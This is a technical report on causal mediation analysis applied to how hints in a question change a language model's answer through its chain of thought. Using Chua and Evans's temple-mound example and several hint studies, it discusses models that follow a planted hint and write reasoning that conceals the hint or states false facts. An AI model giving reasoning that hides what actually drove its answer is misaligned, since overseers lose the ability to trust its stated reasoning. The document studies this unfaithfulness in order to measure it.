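# Natural direct and indirect effects of a question on a language model's answer through its chain of thought

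## Written reasoning as a cause standing between question and answer

Methods of causal mediation analysis divide the effect of a cause on an outcome into a part that passes through an intermediate variable and a part that does not. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl 2013, first published in 2001) uses a standard example from a 1976 paper by Germund Hesslow, in which a birth-control pill may cause thrombosis. The pill also prevents pregnancy, which itself raises the risk of thrombosis. The pill's overall effect therefore combines the harm it may do directly with the benefit of preventing pregnancies.

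A language model that reasons in writing has a similar structure. The question is the cause, the answer is the outcome, and the chain of thought (the chain) that the model writes before answering is the mediator. The question affects the chain, which in turn affects the answer. Roughly, the natural indirect effect is the question's effect on the answer through changes in the chain, and the natural direct effect is its effect when the chain stays as it was. People read chains to find out why a model answered as it did, so it matters how much of the question's effect goes through the chain.

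Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, gave the reasoning model QwQ-32b-Preview a multiple-choice exam question about the culture of the temple-mound builders. The model correctly answered (A) Mississippian. When they added a line at the start saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, the model switched to (B) Hohokam. The paper prints two chains of thought that end in B. In one, the model identifies Mississippian as the best fit, then notes the professor's choice and defers to it. The other never mentions the professor and simply asserts that Hohokam culture is associated with the temple mounds before concluding B.

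It is hard to tell from the second chain how much of the switch from A to B happened through the written reasoning. The chain's false claim about the Hohokam supports B with or without the professor's hint, so the hint may well have worked through the text, even though it doesn't appear there. Or perhaps the model would have answered B after almost any chain, because the professor's line was still in its context when it answered. Reading the chain more closely won't settle this, but it might help to put the hinted chain after the plain question and the plain chain after the hinted question, and see how the model answers.

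Hints usually have some total effect on a model's answers that can be divided into direct and indirect parts. Chua and Evans report that their hints switch around 10% to 30% of the reasoning models' answers. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tried six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and found average switching rates from 20.2% to 44.6%, depending on the model.

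### How a model writes a chain and an answer

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, write the cycle down as a causal model. A neural network takes the prompt and everything written so far and computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. A separate procedure, the sampler, draws one token from that distribution. The program appends the token to the text, and the cycle repeats until the sampler draws a special end token. If $s_{i-1}$ is the text so far,

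$$d_i = f_D(s_{i-1}), \qquad t_i = f_T(d_i, u_i), \qquad s_i = s_{i-1} \circ t_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the distribution over next tokens, $t_i$ is the token drawn, $u_i$ is the random noise that the sampler uses and $\circ$ means appending. In this model all the randomness enters through $u_i$. The same text always gives the same distribution.

A setting called temperature controls how much that randomness matters. A high temperature flattens the distribution, and a temperature near zero concentrates it on the single most probable token. Experimenters often choose zero so that each question yields one chain, but Chua and Evans found that models sampled at temperature zero still switched their answers around 1% to 5% of the time because of indeterminism and sensitivity to incidental wording. A hint's effect is worth splitting into direct and indirect parts only if the hint changes answers more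 often than that.

The cycle works the same way whoever wrote the text so far, so an experimenter can write a chain by hand, or copy one from another run, place it after the question and let the model continue from there. Chatzi and colleagues illustrate this with a model that names blue as its favourite colour; they replace "blue" with "purple" and have the model generate the rest again. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) similarly describes inserting sentences into the reasoning section of a model's output, such as an instruction to avoid Einstein because "his name has been co-opted by pseudo-scientific groups". When the inserted chain comes from a run on a different question, the operation is a splice.

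Commercial services don't always let researchers splice reasoning from one question into another. According to Anthropic's 2025 documentation, developers could write the opening of a Claude model's reply, but not when the model was using extended thinking. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* states that some Claude models now tie each block of reasoning to the system prompt, the tools and every earlier message, so the block can't be moved freely to another question. Anthropic says on a support page that it aims to make it harder for others to train models on Claude's outputs. Open-weight models are therefore better suited to splicing experiments.

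The network also computes a great deal that never appears in the text. At every token it builds a set of internal vectors, the hidden state, and the computation at later tokens uses vectors from earlier ones. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a toy example. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" because one component copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a second component turns the combination into a higher score for "Prize". Similarly, the computation of the answer can use vectors at the question's tokens as well as the chain's. After a splice, the network recomputes all these vectors from the new text, so the same words in the chain can have different hidden states under a different question. This may or may not undermine the simple graph that comes next.

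### Three nodes and three arrows

The graph has an arrow from question to chain, one from chain to answer, and one directly from question to answer. Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, drew it with the chain as mediator, and Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, use it for the professor hint. The graph follows the order of generation. The model samples a chain given the question, then an answer given the question and the chain. The direct arrow is included because the question stays in the context while the model answers.

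In a causal graph, an arrow allows for a direct effect, and a missing arrow represents the claim that there is none (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025, *Causal Inference*). Whether an effect is "direct" depends on which nodes are included in the graph. Here, the direct effect is any influence of the question on the answer that doesn't involve changing the words of the chain of thought, however much computation happens along the way.

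No arrow points into the question, which is an advantage over most applied work. In Wang and colleagues' example of a job-training programme, people who enrol may be more motivated than people who don't, and motivation helps them find work anyway. No hidden trait of that kind separates the plain question from the hinted one, because the experimenter creates the hinted version by adding a line to the plain one.

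An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, replacing the equation that normally determines it, and leaves every other equation unchanged. Intervening on the question means typing a different one. Intervening on the chain means supplying a text $c$ where the model would have written its own, while the network that reads the text and answers stays the same.

A potential outcome is the value that a variable would take under a given intervention. Two of them are enough here. $C(q)$ is the chain the model writes when the question is $q$, and $Y(q, c)$ is the answer it gives to $q$ after the chain $c$. Left to itself the model answers after its own chain, so

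$$Y(q) = Y(q, C(q)).$$

At temperatures above zero, $C(q)$ is a random draw from a distribution over texts, so one has to average over many draws. $Y(q, c)$ may be the option the model picks or a number, such as the probability the model assigns to option B given $q$ and $c$. If it is a number, there is no need to sample an answer.

We write $Y$ with two arguments because $c$ need not be the chain the model writes for $q$. Let $q^*$ be the plain temple-mound question and $q$ the hinted one. Chua and Evans ran $Y(q^*, C(q^*))$, which gave A, and $Y(q, C(q))$, which gave B. The change from the first to the second is the total effect. The natural direct effect compares the plain run with $Y(q, C(q^*))$, and the natural indirect effect compares it with $Y(q^*, C(q))$.

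### Every effect needs two questions

Pearl's definitions measure the effect of a value $x$ against a reference value $x^*$, and any value can serve as the reference. For a language model, $q^*$ is the reference question and $q$ the changed question, and every effect is a contrast between the two. The reference is another question because a question has no "off" value comparable to the placebo in a drug trial. Without a question, the model would have no options to choose among, and there would be no answer to score.

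Natural effects measure how a particular question affects the answer, rather than how much questions affect answers in general. Schamberg, Xie and colleagues (2020) illustrate the difference with a lottery in *Direct and Indirect Effects*. Winning has a large effect on a person's spending, but an information-theoretic measure of the lottery's overall effect is near zero because hardly anyone wins. That measure depends on how common each value of the cause is, so for a model it would depend on which questions happened to be in the pool.

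The two questions have to be exact strings. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) follows the slogan "no causation without manipulation" and regards body mass index, without further clarification, as an ill-defined intervention, because a person can reach a given index in many ways that need not have the same consequences. "Making the question harder" is ill-defined for the same reason, and "adding a professor's opinion" is too, to a lesser degree. One version in Chua and Evans gives the professor an IQ of 130, while Young's version mentions a well-established answer. Young warns that his more explicit wording may raise the rate at which hints work.

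What the split measures depends on how the question is changed. Adding a hint doesn't change the correct answer, so the split shows how a cue the model doesn't need affects its answer. The size of the effect varies widely between hints. Young ran each type 5,976 times, and his case counts imply that a line about unauthorized access to the answer key switched about 54% of answers, the professor hint about 34%, and a claim about the model's own earlier answer about 11%. Moving the target option to position A switched only about 3%.

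Swapping an entity in the question changes the problem itself. Paul and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite reasoning questions and filtered the results by hand. In one, "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" became the same question about Neptune. The right answer changes from no to yes, so the model's answer should change too. Separating the direct and indirect effects then tests whether the facts stated in the chain cause that change. The swap also makes the combined text awkward, since a chain about Vulcan now follows a question about Neptune, whereas a chain written for a hinted question can follow the plain question naturally if it omits the hint.

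Changing a number in the question is an even narrower test. Suppose $q^*$ asks for the price of 12 pencils at 3 dollars each and $q$ asks for the price of 13. We then put the chain for $q^*$, which ends in 36, after $q$. If the model answers 36, it has taken the result from the chain. If it answers 39, the new question has affected the answer despite the chain. This is close to testing whether the model copies or recalculates, and I don't expect the result to carry over to the case of professors.

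Comparing two questions reveals only the effects of what differs between them. Heimersheim and Nanda make this point about experiments that copy internal vectors from one run of a model into another. Comparing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" identifies the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while comparing it with an Italian version identifies the parts that deal with language. Likewise, if a chain of thought does the same work for both questions, the indirect effect is zero, even if the model could answer neither question without that work.

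The measured effects also depend on which question serves as the reference. A model might answer B only if the professor's line and the chain written under it are both present, and answer A otherwise. Adding either one alone to the plain question then leaves the answer at A, but removing either one from the hinted question changes the answer from B to A. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this asymmetry for components joined by a logical AND, and a question and its chain can behave the same way.

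### The scale on which answers differ

Pearl measures effects as differences but notes that ratios or other comparisons would also work. Studies of chain of thought differ in which quantity they compare. Zaman and Srivastava use the probability of the hinted option and, separately, the summed probability of the other options. Paul and colleagues use accuracy, which requires an answer key that an entity swap can change. A third choice is the log-odds of an option, $\log(p/(1-p))$, which is close to the raw scores (logits) that the network converts into probabilities.

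These scales can split the same behaviour differently. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Take an invented model with two options, in which the hint adds 2.5 to the log-odds of B directly and another 2.5 through the chain:

| Question | Chain written for | Log-odds of B | Probability of B | Choice at temperature zero |
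|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain | plain question | −4.0 | 1.8% | A |
| hinted | plain question | −1.5 | 18.2% | A |
| plain | hinted question | −1.5 | 18.2% | A |
| hinted | hinted question | +1.0 | 73.1% | B |

In log-odds, each of the two routes accounts for half the effect. In probability, each change alone adds 16.4 of the total 71.3 points, and about 38 points appear only when both changes occur together. Neither change alone affects accuracy.

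The same problem arises in medical statistics. *Regression-based approach for natural direct and indirect relative risk* (2026) notes that risk differences, risk ratios and odds ratios can differ substantially when the outcome is not rare. This applies to hints that switch a third of all answers. On ratio scales, the direct and indirect effects multiply to give the total effect, so their logarithms add, as *Quantifying Inconsistent Mediation* (2026) explains. *On the Testing of complete causal mediation and its applications* (2025) therefore computes the mediated share, when cause and mediator do not interact, as the log of the indirect odds ratio divided by the sum of the logs of the direct and indirect odds ratios. For the invented model, that share is 2.5 out of 5.

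The divergence also occurs in real networks. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that in one experiment on GPT-2 XL, the last token of a sentence's subject looked more important when the effect was measured by probability than by logit difference.

Heimersheim and Nanda mostly trust the logit difference, because contributions inside the network tend to add up on that scale, while accuracy doesn't reflect contributions too small to cross a threshold. They also recommend computing several measures, which seems wise for splices because the logit difference between B and A can rise either when B gains support or when A loses it. A foreign chain that merely confuses the model will push its answers towards an even spread, so if B started at 1.8%, confusion alone will look like an effect in B's favour.

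## Controlled and natural effects defined

To find the part of a hint's effect that bypasses the chain, an experimenter who has settled on two questions and a scale must also choose how to keep the chain the same while the question changes. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2021), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, note that most notions of a direct effect involve a mediator that remains unchanged, but that they differ over what "unchanged" means. The experimenter can pick a text and place it after both questions, which yields a controlled direct effect. Or the experimenter can let the model write a chain for the plain question and place that chain after both questions, which yields the natural direct effect.

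### Fixing the chain at a chosen text

In Pearl's definition, applied here to questions and chains, the controlled direct effect (CDE) at a text $c$ is

$$\text{CDE}(c) = E[Y(q, c)] - E[Y(q^*, c)],$$

where $E$ stands for an average over the model's sampling noise. If the outcome is the probability that the model assigns to option B, no noise remains to average over, and two runs are enough.

Each text that the chain of thought could be fixed to has its own controlled direct effect. Even for a mediator with only two values, Kaufman, MacLehose and Kaufman (2004), in *A further critique of the analytic strategy of adjusting for covariates*, see no general reason for the two controlled effects to agree. A chain of thought has many more possible values, because it can be any text. The professor's hint might have no effect on the answer after a chain that ends "so the answer is clearly A" and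 a large effect after one that ends "I can't decide between A and B". With an empty chain, the controlled effect is the hint's effect on a model that answers straight away.

A controlled effect is useful when we care about a particular chain of thought. A developer who plans to make a model reason from a fixed template would want to know how a hint affects the answer given that template, regardless of what the model would have written on its own. Pearl calls this the prescriptive reading of a direct effect, because the experimenter prescribes the value of the mediator.

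### Leaving the chain as the model would have written it

Pearl explains the alternative with a drug that gives some patients headaches. Those patients tend to take aspirin, which may act on the disease or change how well the drug works. Doctors who want to know whether to encourage aspirin during treatment need the controlled effects, which are the drug's effect when everybody takes a set dose of aspirin and its effect when nobody takes any.

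The manufacturer, however, may want to know whether the drug would still work if chemists eliminated the headaches it causes. The manufacturer can't learn this from a single controlled effect, because patients would still take different amounts of aspirin for other reasons, and the drug's effectiveness may also vary between patients. The manufacturer needs the drug's effect when each patient takes as much aspirin as they would without the drug. Pearl calls this the descriptive reading, and the effect a natural one.

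A controlled direct effect can be nonzero even when the natural direct effect is zero. Pearl imagines a patient who always takes aspirin during treatment and never otherwise, and whose treatment works only in combination with aspirin. If aspirin is fixed at some positive dose, the treatment has an effect, so the controlled direct effect at that dose is not zero. The natural direct effect holds aspirin at the amount the patient would take if untreated. That amount is none, and the treatment does nothing without aspirin, so the natural direct effect is zero.

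A language model could behave in the same way. Suppose that it ends its chain in doubt between A and B only when the professor's line is in the question, and that it follows the professor only when its chain ends in doubt:

| Question | Chain | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| plain | settles on A (as written for the plain question) | A |
| hinted | settles on A | A |
| plain | ends in doubt (as written for the hinted question) | A |
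| hinted | ends in doubt | B |

After the doubtful chain, adding the hint changes the answer from A to B, so the controlled effect at that chain is as large as possible. The natural direct effect is zero, because the chain that the model writes for the plain question concludes A, and adding the hint after that chain is fixed doesn't change the answer. A user who typed the hinted question would still see the answer switch to B.

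In general, the natural direct effect (NDE) is

$$\text{NDE} = E[Y(q, C(q^*))] - E[Y(q^*, C(q^*))].$$

The term after the minus sign is the model's ordinary behaviour on the plain question, so the only unusual run is the one that places the plain question's chain after the hinted question. The NDE is the effect the hint would have if it were in the model's context while the model answered but not while it reasoned. Pearl finds the same idea in a 1996 US court ruling on job discrimination, where the central question was whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race, age or sex and everything else had been the same. For a language model, the chain is what stays the same.

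At temperature zero, $C(q^*)$ is a single text and the NDE is the controlled effect at that text. The distinction matters when the chain varies, either over repeated draws or across questions. No single chain would make sense after 500 different exam questions unless it is empty or generic. The natural effect pairs each question with the chain the model writes for its plain version, much as Pearl's manufacturer has to accept each patient's own aspirin habits.

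Robins and Greenland (1992) described this effect for epidemiology before Pearl did, in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, and called it the "pure direct effect". They also showed that even a randomized crossover trial, in which each patient gets both treatments in turn, can't separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. Pearl (2014) writes in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation* that researchers abandoned natural effects for nine years because of this limitation, until his own paper gave conditions under which data could determine them.

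### The indirect effect has no controlled version

The natural indirect effect (NIE) keeps the question at its reference value and changes only the chain:

$$\text{NIE} = E[Y(q^*, C(q))] - E[Y(q^*, C(q^*))].$$

In the aspirin example, doctors would withhold the drug but give the patient the amount of aspirin that patient would have taken if given the drug. For a language model, the hint would be present while the model reasons and removed before it answers.

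*Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (Didelez, Dawid and Geneletti, 2006) describes a study design that works like this splice. Researchers change the sex on the CVs of men and women to male, and managers then read the CVs and decide on promotions. The qualifications are unchanged, so any remaining gap in promotions between men and women is an effect of sex through qualifications. A chain written under a hint and then placed after the plain question corresponds to a woman's CV relabelled as male.

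The NIE has no controlled counterpart. Fixing the chain isolates the direct path because it blocks any effect that would pass through the chain. Isolating the indirect path in the same way would require fixing a variable on the direct path, but the direct arrow in the graph runs from question to answer with nothing in between. Fixing the question doesn't help either, since a question that can't change has no effect by any route. The NIE instead uses the question twice with different values, $q$ for writing the chain and $q^*$ for answering. Pearl describes this as deactivating a path rather than holding a variable constant.

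Didelez and colleagues reject defining an indirect effect as the total effect minus a controlled direct effect, because this difference can be nonzero even when the cause has no influence on the mediator. The numerical example below includes such a case.

In an editing experiment, the experimenter keeps the question fixed and replaces one chain with another, which measures $Y(q, c') - Y(q, c)$. *A First Course in Causal Inference* notes that this is the effect of the mediator on the outcome and says it is not a meaningful definition of an indirect effect.

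Many experiments on written reasoning involve editing it. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) finds that editing the intermediate structures that models reason through disrupts an existing answer more reliably than it corrects a wrong one. In one test, Zaman and Srivastava kept the hinted question, replaced the whole chain with three dots and checked whether the answer changed.

Such experiments show how much the answer depends on the chain. How much of a hint's effect goes through the chain also depends on whether and how the hint changes the chain. If a model always followed its chain but wrote the same chain with or without the professor's line, every serious edit to the chain would change its answer, but the natural indirect effect of the hint would still be zero.

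### A hint worked through in numbers

Suppose a hint points to option B, and every chain is one of two kinds. It either supports the hinted answer ($s$) or supports the model's default answer ($d$). This is a big simplification, because it treats all chains of one kind as having the same effect on the answer. The invented figures are as follows:

| Question | Share of chains that are $s$ | Share that are $d$ | Probability of B after $s$ | Probability of B after $d$ |
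|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain ($q^*$) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| hinted ($q$) | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.25 |

Each of the four combinations of question and chain gives an average probability of B:

$$
\begin{aligned}
E[Y(q^*, C(q^*))] &= 0.1 \times 0.40 + 0.9 \times 0.05 = 0.085 \\
E[Y(q, C(q^*))] &= 0.1 \times 0.95 + 0.9 \times 0.25 = 0.320 \\
E[Y(q^*, C(q))] &= 0.7 \times 0.40 + 0.3 \times 0.05 = 0.295 \\
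E[Y(q, C(q))] &= 0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.25 = 0.740
\end{aligned}
$$

The two lines that mix the questions use the mediation formula. The formula is valid if the answer to one question after a fixed chain is independent of the chain the other question would have produced.

The total effect of the hint is $0.740 - 0.085 = 0.655$. The NDE is $0.320 - 0.085 = 0.235$, and the NIE is $0.295 - 0.085 = 0.21$.

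The NDE also follows from the controlled effects. After a supportive chain the hint raises the probability of B from 0.40 to 0.95, a controlled effect of 0.55. After a default chain it raises it from 0.05 to 0.25, a controlled effect of 0.20. Pearl shows that in a simple graph like this one the NDE is the average of the controlled effects, weighted by how often each value of the mediator occurs under the reference condition. Without the hint, 10% of chains are supportive, so

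$$\text{NDE} = 0.1 \times 0.55 + 0.9 \times 0.20 = 0.235.$$

The result is close to 0.20 because the model rarely writes a supportive chain unprompted. Testing the hint only after supportive chains would have shown an effect more than twice as large.

The NIE has a similar breakdown. For a mediator with two values, *A First Course in Causal Inference* gives the indirect effect as the effect of the cause on the mediator times the effect of the mediator on the outcome. The hint raises the share of supportive chains by 0.6, and under the plain question a supportive chain raises the probability of B by 0.35, so the NIE is 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.21. An experiment that replaced a default chain with a supportive one under the plain question would measure only the 0.35, and would get the same figure even if the hint never changed a chain.

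The figures also show that subtracting a controlled effect from the total does not isolate the effect through the chain. The remainder is 0.105 with the chain fixed at $s$ and 0.455 with it fixed at $d$. Suppose the hint does not affect the chains, so that 10% are supportive under both questions. The total effect drops to 0.235, all of it direct, but the remainders are −0.315 and 0.035 rather than zero.

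### Two ways of reaching the total

The NDE and the NIE add up to 0.445, 0.21 less than the total effect of 0.655. To explain the difference, we can split the move from the plain run to the hinted run into two changes, one to the question and one to the chain, which can come in either order.

If the question changes first, the probability of B goes from 0.085 to 0.320 and then to 0.740. The rise to 0.320 is the NDE. The rise from there is the effect of the changed chain with the hint already in place, called the total NIE. If the chain changes first, the probability goes from 0.085 to 0.295, which is the NIE, and the remaining rise to 0.740 is the total NDE. Hence

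$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{total effect} &= \underbrace{E[Y(q, C(q^*))] - E[Y(q^*, C(q^*))]}_{\text{NDE} \,=\, 0.235} + \underbrace{E[Y(q, C(q))] - E[Y(q, C(q^*))]}_{\text{total NIE} \,=\, 0.42} \\
&= \underbrace{E[Y(q, C(q))] - E[Y(q^*, C(q))]}_{\text{total NDE} \,=\, 0.445} + \underbrace{E[Y(q^*, C(q))] - E[Y(q^*, C(q^*))]}_{\text{NIE} \,=\, 0.21}.
\end{aligned}
$$

Robins and colleagues trace both decompositions to the 1992 paper. Nabi and Benkeser (2026) still use that paper's terms in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*, calling the plain NDE and NIE the "pure" effects. They add that the corresponding parts of the two decompositions are equal only when the cause and mediator don't interact on the additive scale.

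Pearl reaches the same result by reversing the change. Removing the hint from the hinted question has a natural indirect effect of −0.42, and subtracting this from the NDE of 0.235 gives 0.655. In a linear model, reversing a change only flips the sign of its effects, so the NDE and the NIE do add up to the total.

The missing 0.21 is the interaction:

$$E[Y(q, C(q))] - E[Y(q, C(q^*))] - E[Y(q^*, C(q))] + E[Y(q^*, C(q^*))].$$

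The interaction arises because a supportive chain raises the probability of B by 0.35 under the plain question and by 0.70 under the hinted one. The extra 0.35, multiplied by the 0.6 rise in the probability of a supportive chain, is 0.21. (The interaction equals the NIE here only because 0.70 is twice 0.35.) If the probability of B with both the hint and a supportive chain were 0.60 instead of 0.95, the hint would add 0.20 after either kind of chain. The interaction would then be zero, the NDE would equal both controlled effects, and the total effect would be $0.20 + 0.21 = 0.41$.

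The hint and the chain reinforce each other on the log-odds scale as well. A supportive chain adds about 2.5 to the log-odds of B under the plain question and about 4.0 under the hinted one. In other cases, changing the scale can remove an interaction, as in the earlier invented model whose two routes added up exactly in log-odds.

In extreme cases, the interaction accounts for the whole effect. The model that follows the professor only after a doubtful chain has an NDE and an NIE of zero, yet the hint switches its answer every time. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* gives a medical example from a book by Pearl and Mackenzie. A drug activates a protein, and the disease is treated only when both the drug and the active protein are present.

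The interaction can also be negative. For example, a model might answer B if the hint is present or if its chain supports B, with the chain supporting B only when it is generated with the hint in the prompt. Adding the hint alone switches the answer to B, and so does swapping in the chain generated with the hint. If a switch counts as 1, the NDE, the NIE and the total effect are all 1, so the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

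Kaufman and colleagues had both patterns in mind when they criticized the decompositions common in epidemiology. The effect on such a patient looks direct when the mediator is fixed at one value and indirect when it is fixed at the other. They concluded that, even without confounding, adjusting for the mediator reliably splits a total effect only if the population contains no such patients.

### The share mediated

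Researchers often want a single percentage for how much of an effect goes through the mediator. In the example, the same model and hint give two different percentages. The total NIE is 64% of the total effect ($0.42/0.655$), and the NIE is 32% of it ($0.21/0.655$).

Pearl's 2014 article describes the total effect minus the NDE as the part of the response "owed to" mediation, which would disappear if the mediator could not respond to the cause. It describes the NIE as the part "explained by" mediation, which the changed mediator would produce on its own. If the chains could not react to the hint, the hint's effect would fall from 0.655 to 0.235, so 64% of the effect requires the changed chains. Placing the changed chains after the plain question produces a rise of 0.21, so they are enough on their own to account for 32% of the effect.

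The gap can be wider than this. In Pearl's own example, an enhanced training programme raises students' chance of passing an exam by 46 percentage points and also gets more of them to spend over three hours a week on homework. About 30% of the gain depends on the additional homework, but the same homework without the programme would raise the chance of passing by only 3.5 points, or 7.6% of the gain (Pearl prints 7%). A school that hoped to save money by replacing the programme with encouragement to do homework would need the smaller figure, while a critic who asked how much the programme would achieve if it left homework unchanged would need the larger one.

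For hints, the choice similarly depends on what one wants to change. If a developer is considering hiding the professor's line from the model while it reasons and showing it only for the answer, the relevant figure is 64%, which is how much of the effect would go away. The 32% figure is relevant to whether the text of a hinted chain would mislead a model that never saw the hint.

Authors use "natural indirect effect" for both quantities. *A First Course in Causal Inference* and Didelez and colleagues use it for the effect measured with the cause at its changed value, which this report calls the total NIE. The textbook's reason is that the direct and indirect effects then add up to the total effect. Pearl objects that an indirect effect defined as total minus direct is redundant, and that it doesn't represent the same direction of change as the direct effect. The difference is mostly one of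 labelling, but in the example the indirect effect is either 0.42 or 0.21 depending on which quantity the name refers to. A study that reports an NIE should therefore state which question the model was answering when the chain changed.

Another approach is to give the interaction to neither path. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* sets out a four-way decomposition by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, which splits the total into a controlled direct effect at some reference value of the mediator, a reference interaction, a mediated interaction and the pure indirect effect. The NDE is the sum of the controlled effect and the reference interaction, while the mediated interaction is the 0.21 that the NDE and the NIE leave out. For the hint, the four parts are:

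| Reference chain | Controlled direct effect | Reference interaction | Mediated interaction | NIE | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| default ($d$) | 0.20 | 0.035 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.655 |
| supportive ($s$) | 0.55 | −0.315 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.655 |

The mediated interaction and the NIE are the same in both rows. The other two parts depend on which chain serves as the reference, and real chains of thought offer countless candidates with no obvious zero. It seems simplest to report the NDE, the NIE and the interaction, and to make the further split only when some particular text matters.

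### When direct and indirect effects oppose each other

So far the hint has pushed the answer towards B along both paths. But a hint could push one way directly and the other way through its mediator, like Hesslow's birth-control pill. For instance, the four probabilities of B from the example could stay the same while the professor's line leads the model to argue for its own view, so that supportive chains fall from 40% without the hint to 10% with it. The average probability of B would then be 0.19 for the plain question with its own chains and 0.32 for the hinted question with its own chains. With the chains swapped, it would be 0.53 for the hinted question and 0.085 for the plain one.

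The total effect is then only 0.13. The NDE is 0.34 and the total NIE is −0.21, so the hint sways the model when it answers, but its reasoning, which resists the hint more, offsets over half of that effect. The "share mediated" is −162% in this order and −81% in the other, so neither figure can be interpreted as a share. The negative indirect effects are still meaningful and show that the chain works against the hint.

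*Quantifying Inconsistent Mediation* discusses a trial of a programme to keep high-school football players off anabolic steroids. The programme lowered the players' intention to use steroids by 0.139 overall. It also increased the number of reasons for using them, which was associated with stronger intentions. The direct effect was −0.181 and the indirect effect was 0.042, so the indirect effect's share of the total was −0.30.

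Shares also become very unstable as the total effect approaches zero. In a simulation for the same paper, with 10,000 datasets of 500 observations each and a true share of −19, the estimates ranged from about −13,800 to 24,300. A hint whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel would have this problem. If 77% of the plain chains in the last example had supported B, the direct effect would have been about 0.47 and the total NIE about −0.47, giving a total effect of almost zero. Researchers who analyse only the hints that switch answers would tend to miss such a hint.

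Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, found exact cancellation in a small artificial model of an AI agent. A retrieval step in this model affects the outcome both directly and through a later step, which normally copies the retrieval's result but does the opposite in about one run in ten. In those runs, the direct effect has a size of 0.25 and the effect through the later step is equal and opposite, so the total effect is exactly zero. Mahale also warns against ranking steps by the share of their effect that is mediated. When the two paths oppose each other, the size of that share can exceed one, so a step whose effects largely cancel would rank above one that works entirely through its mediator.

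*Quantifying Inconsistent Mediation* suggests dividing the absolute indirect effect by the sum of the absolute direct and indirect effects. The result lies between 0 and 1, and is 0.19 for the steroid programme. A companion measure gives the fraction of that sum that cancels out, which is 0.38 for the programme. Both measures still depend on whether the question or the chain changes first. For the defiant model, the indirect path accounts for 38% of the sum when the question changes first and 31% when the chain changes first.

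Even the sign of the indirect effect can depend on the order. *A First Course in Causal Inference* constructs an example of this, which it calls a mediator paradox. In a version adapted to hints, the hint turns every default chain into a supportive one. A supportive chain adds 1 to the model's score for B under the plain question but subtracts 0.5 under the hinted one, perhaps because the model discounts reasoning that agrees too closely with the professor. The NIE, measured under the plain question, is therefore +1, while the total NIE, measured under the hinted question, is −0.5. The total NIE is negative even though the hint makes supportive chains more common and those chains raise the score for B by 0.25 on average across equal numbers of plain and hinted questions.

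## What question-swap and hint experiments have measured

Splitting a question's effect completely takes four runs, one for each pairing of the two questions with the two chains. Few published experiments report all four. Paul and colleagues used three in what they believed was the first mediation analysis of whether models rely on their written reasoning. They swapped chains between a question and a changed version of it and compared how often the model was right.

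### Rewritten questions

The researchers used 500 yes/no questions from StrategyQA that each require several facts, 300 arithmetic word problems from GSM8K, and 175 questions from a test of causal understanding. For StrategyQA and the causal test, GPT-4 rewrote each question so that the right answer changed, for example by replacing Vulcan with Neptune. For the arithmetic problems, a program replaced the numbers.

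They measured both effects as falls in accuracy:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{NDE} &= \text{Acc}(q^*, C(q^*)) - \text{Acc}(q, C(q^*)) \\
\text{NIE} &= \text{Acc}(q^*, C(q^*)) - \text{Acc}(q^*, C(q))
\end{aligned}
$$

The signs are the reverse of Pearl's, so a positive number means that the swap made the model less accurate. Paul and colleagues take a large direct effect to mean that the model goes by the question more than by the chain. That makes sense only if they scored every run against the right answer to the original question. The results, in percentage points, are now mainly of historical interest:

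| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | NIE | NDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | ChatGPT | 69.2% | 15.3 | 9.1 |
| StrategyQA | GPT-4 | 93.5% | 40.0 | 22.2 |
| GSM8K | ChatGPT | 70.1% | 56.3 | 1.0 |
| GSM8K | GPT-4 | 81.1% | 21.0 | 30.0 |
| Causal understanding | ChatGPT | 58.8% | 21.1 | 27.4 |
| Causal understanding | GPT-4 | 72.5% | 29.1 | 48.0 |

On arithmetic problems, ChatGPT appears to copy its answer from the chain of thought. If the table reports accuracy for the ordinary run, ChatGPT solved 70.1% of the problems with its own chain but only 13.8% with a chain written for different numbers. When the numbers in the question changed but the chain did not, it gave the old answer 69.1% of the time.

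GPT-4, by contrast, treated the foreign steps as incorrect and went on to write correct ones, according to Paul and colleagues. Its NIE of 21 points therefore measures the effect of the spliced chain together with any corrections GPT-4 added.

The StrategyQA figures are harder to compare because the two models started from very different accuracies. Suppose a model always answers as its chain concludes, and is as accurate on the rewritten questions as on the originals. Since the right answers are opposites, giving GPT-4 the other question's chain would lower its accuracy from 93.5% to 6.5%, a fall of 87 points. ChatGPT's accuracy would fall by only about 38 points. The NIE is 46% of this limit for GPT-4 and 40% for ChatGPT. Paul and colleagues interpret GPT-4's larger effect as a sign that it reasons better over its steps, but most of the difference might come from its higher starting accuracy.

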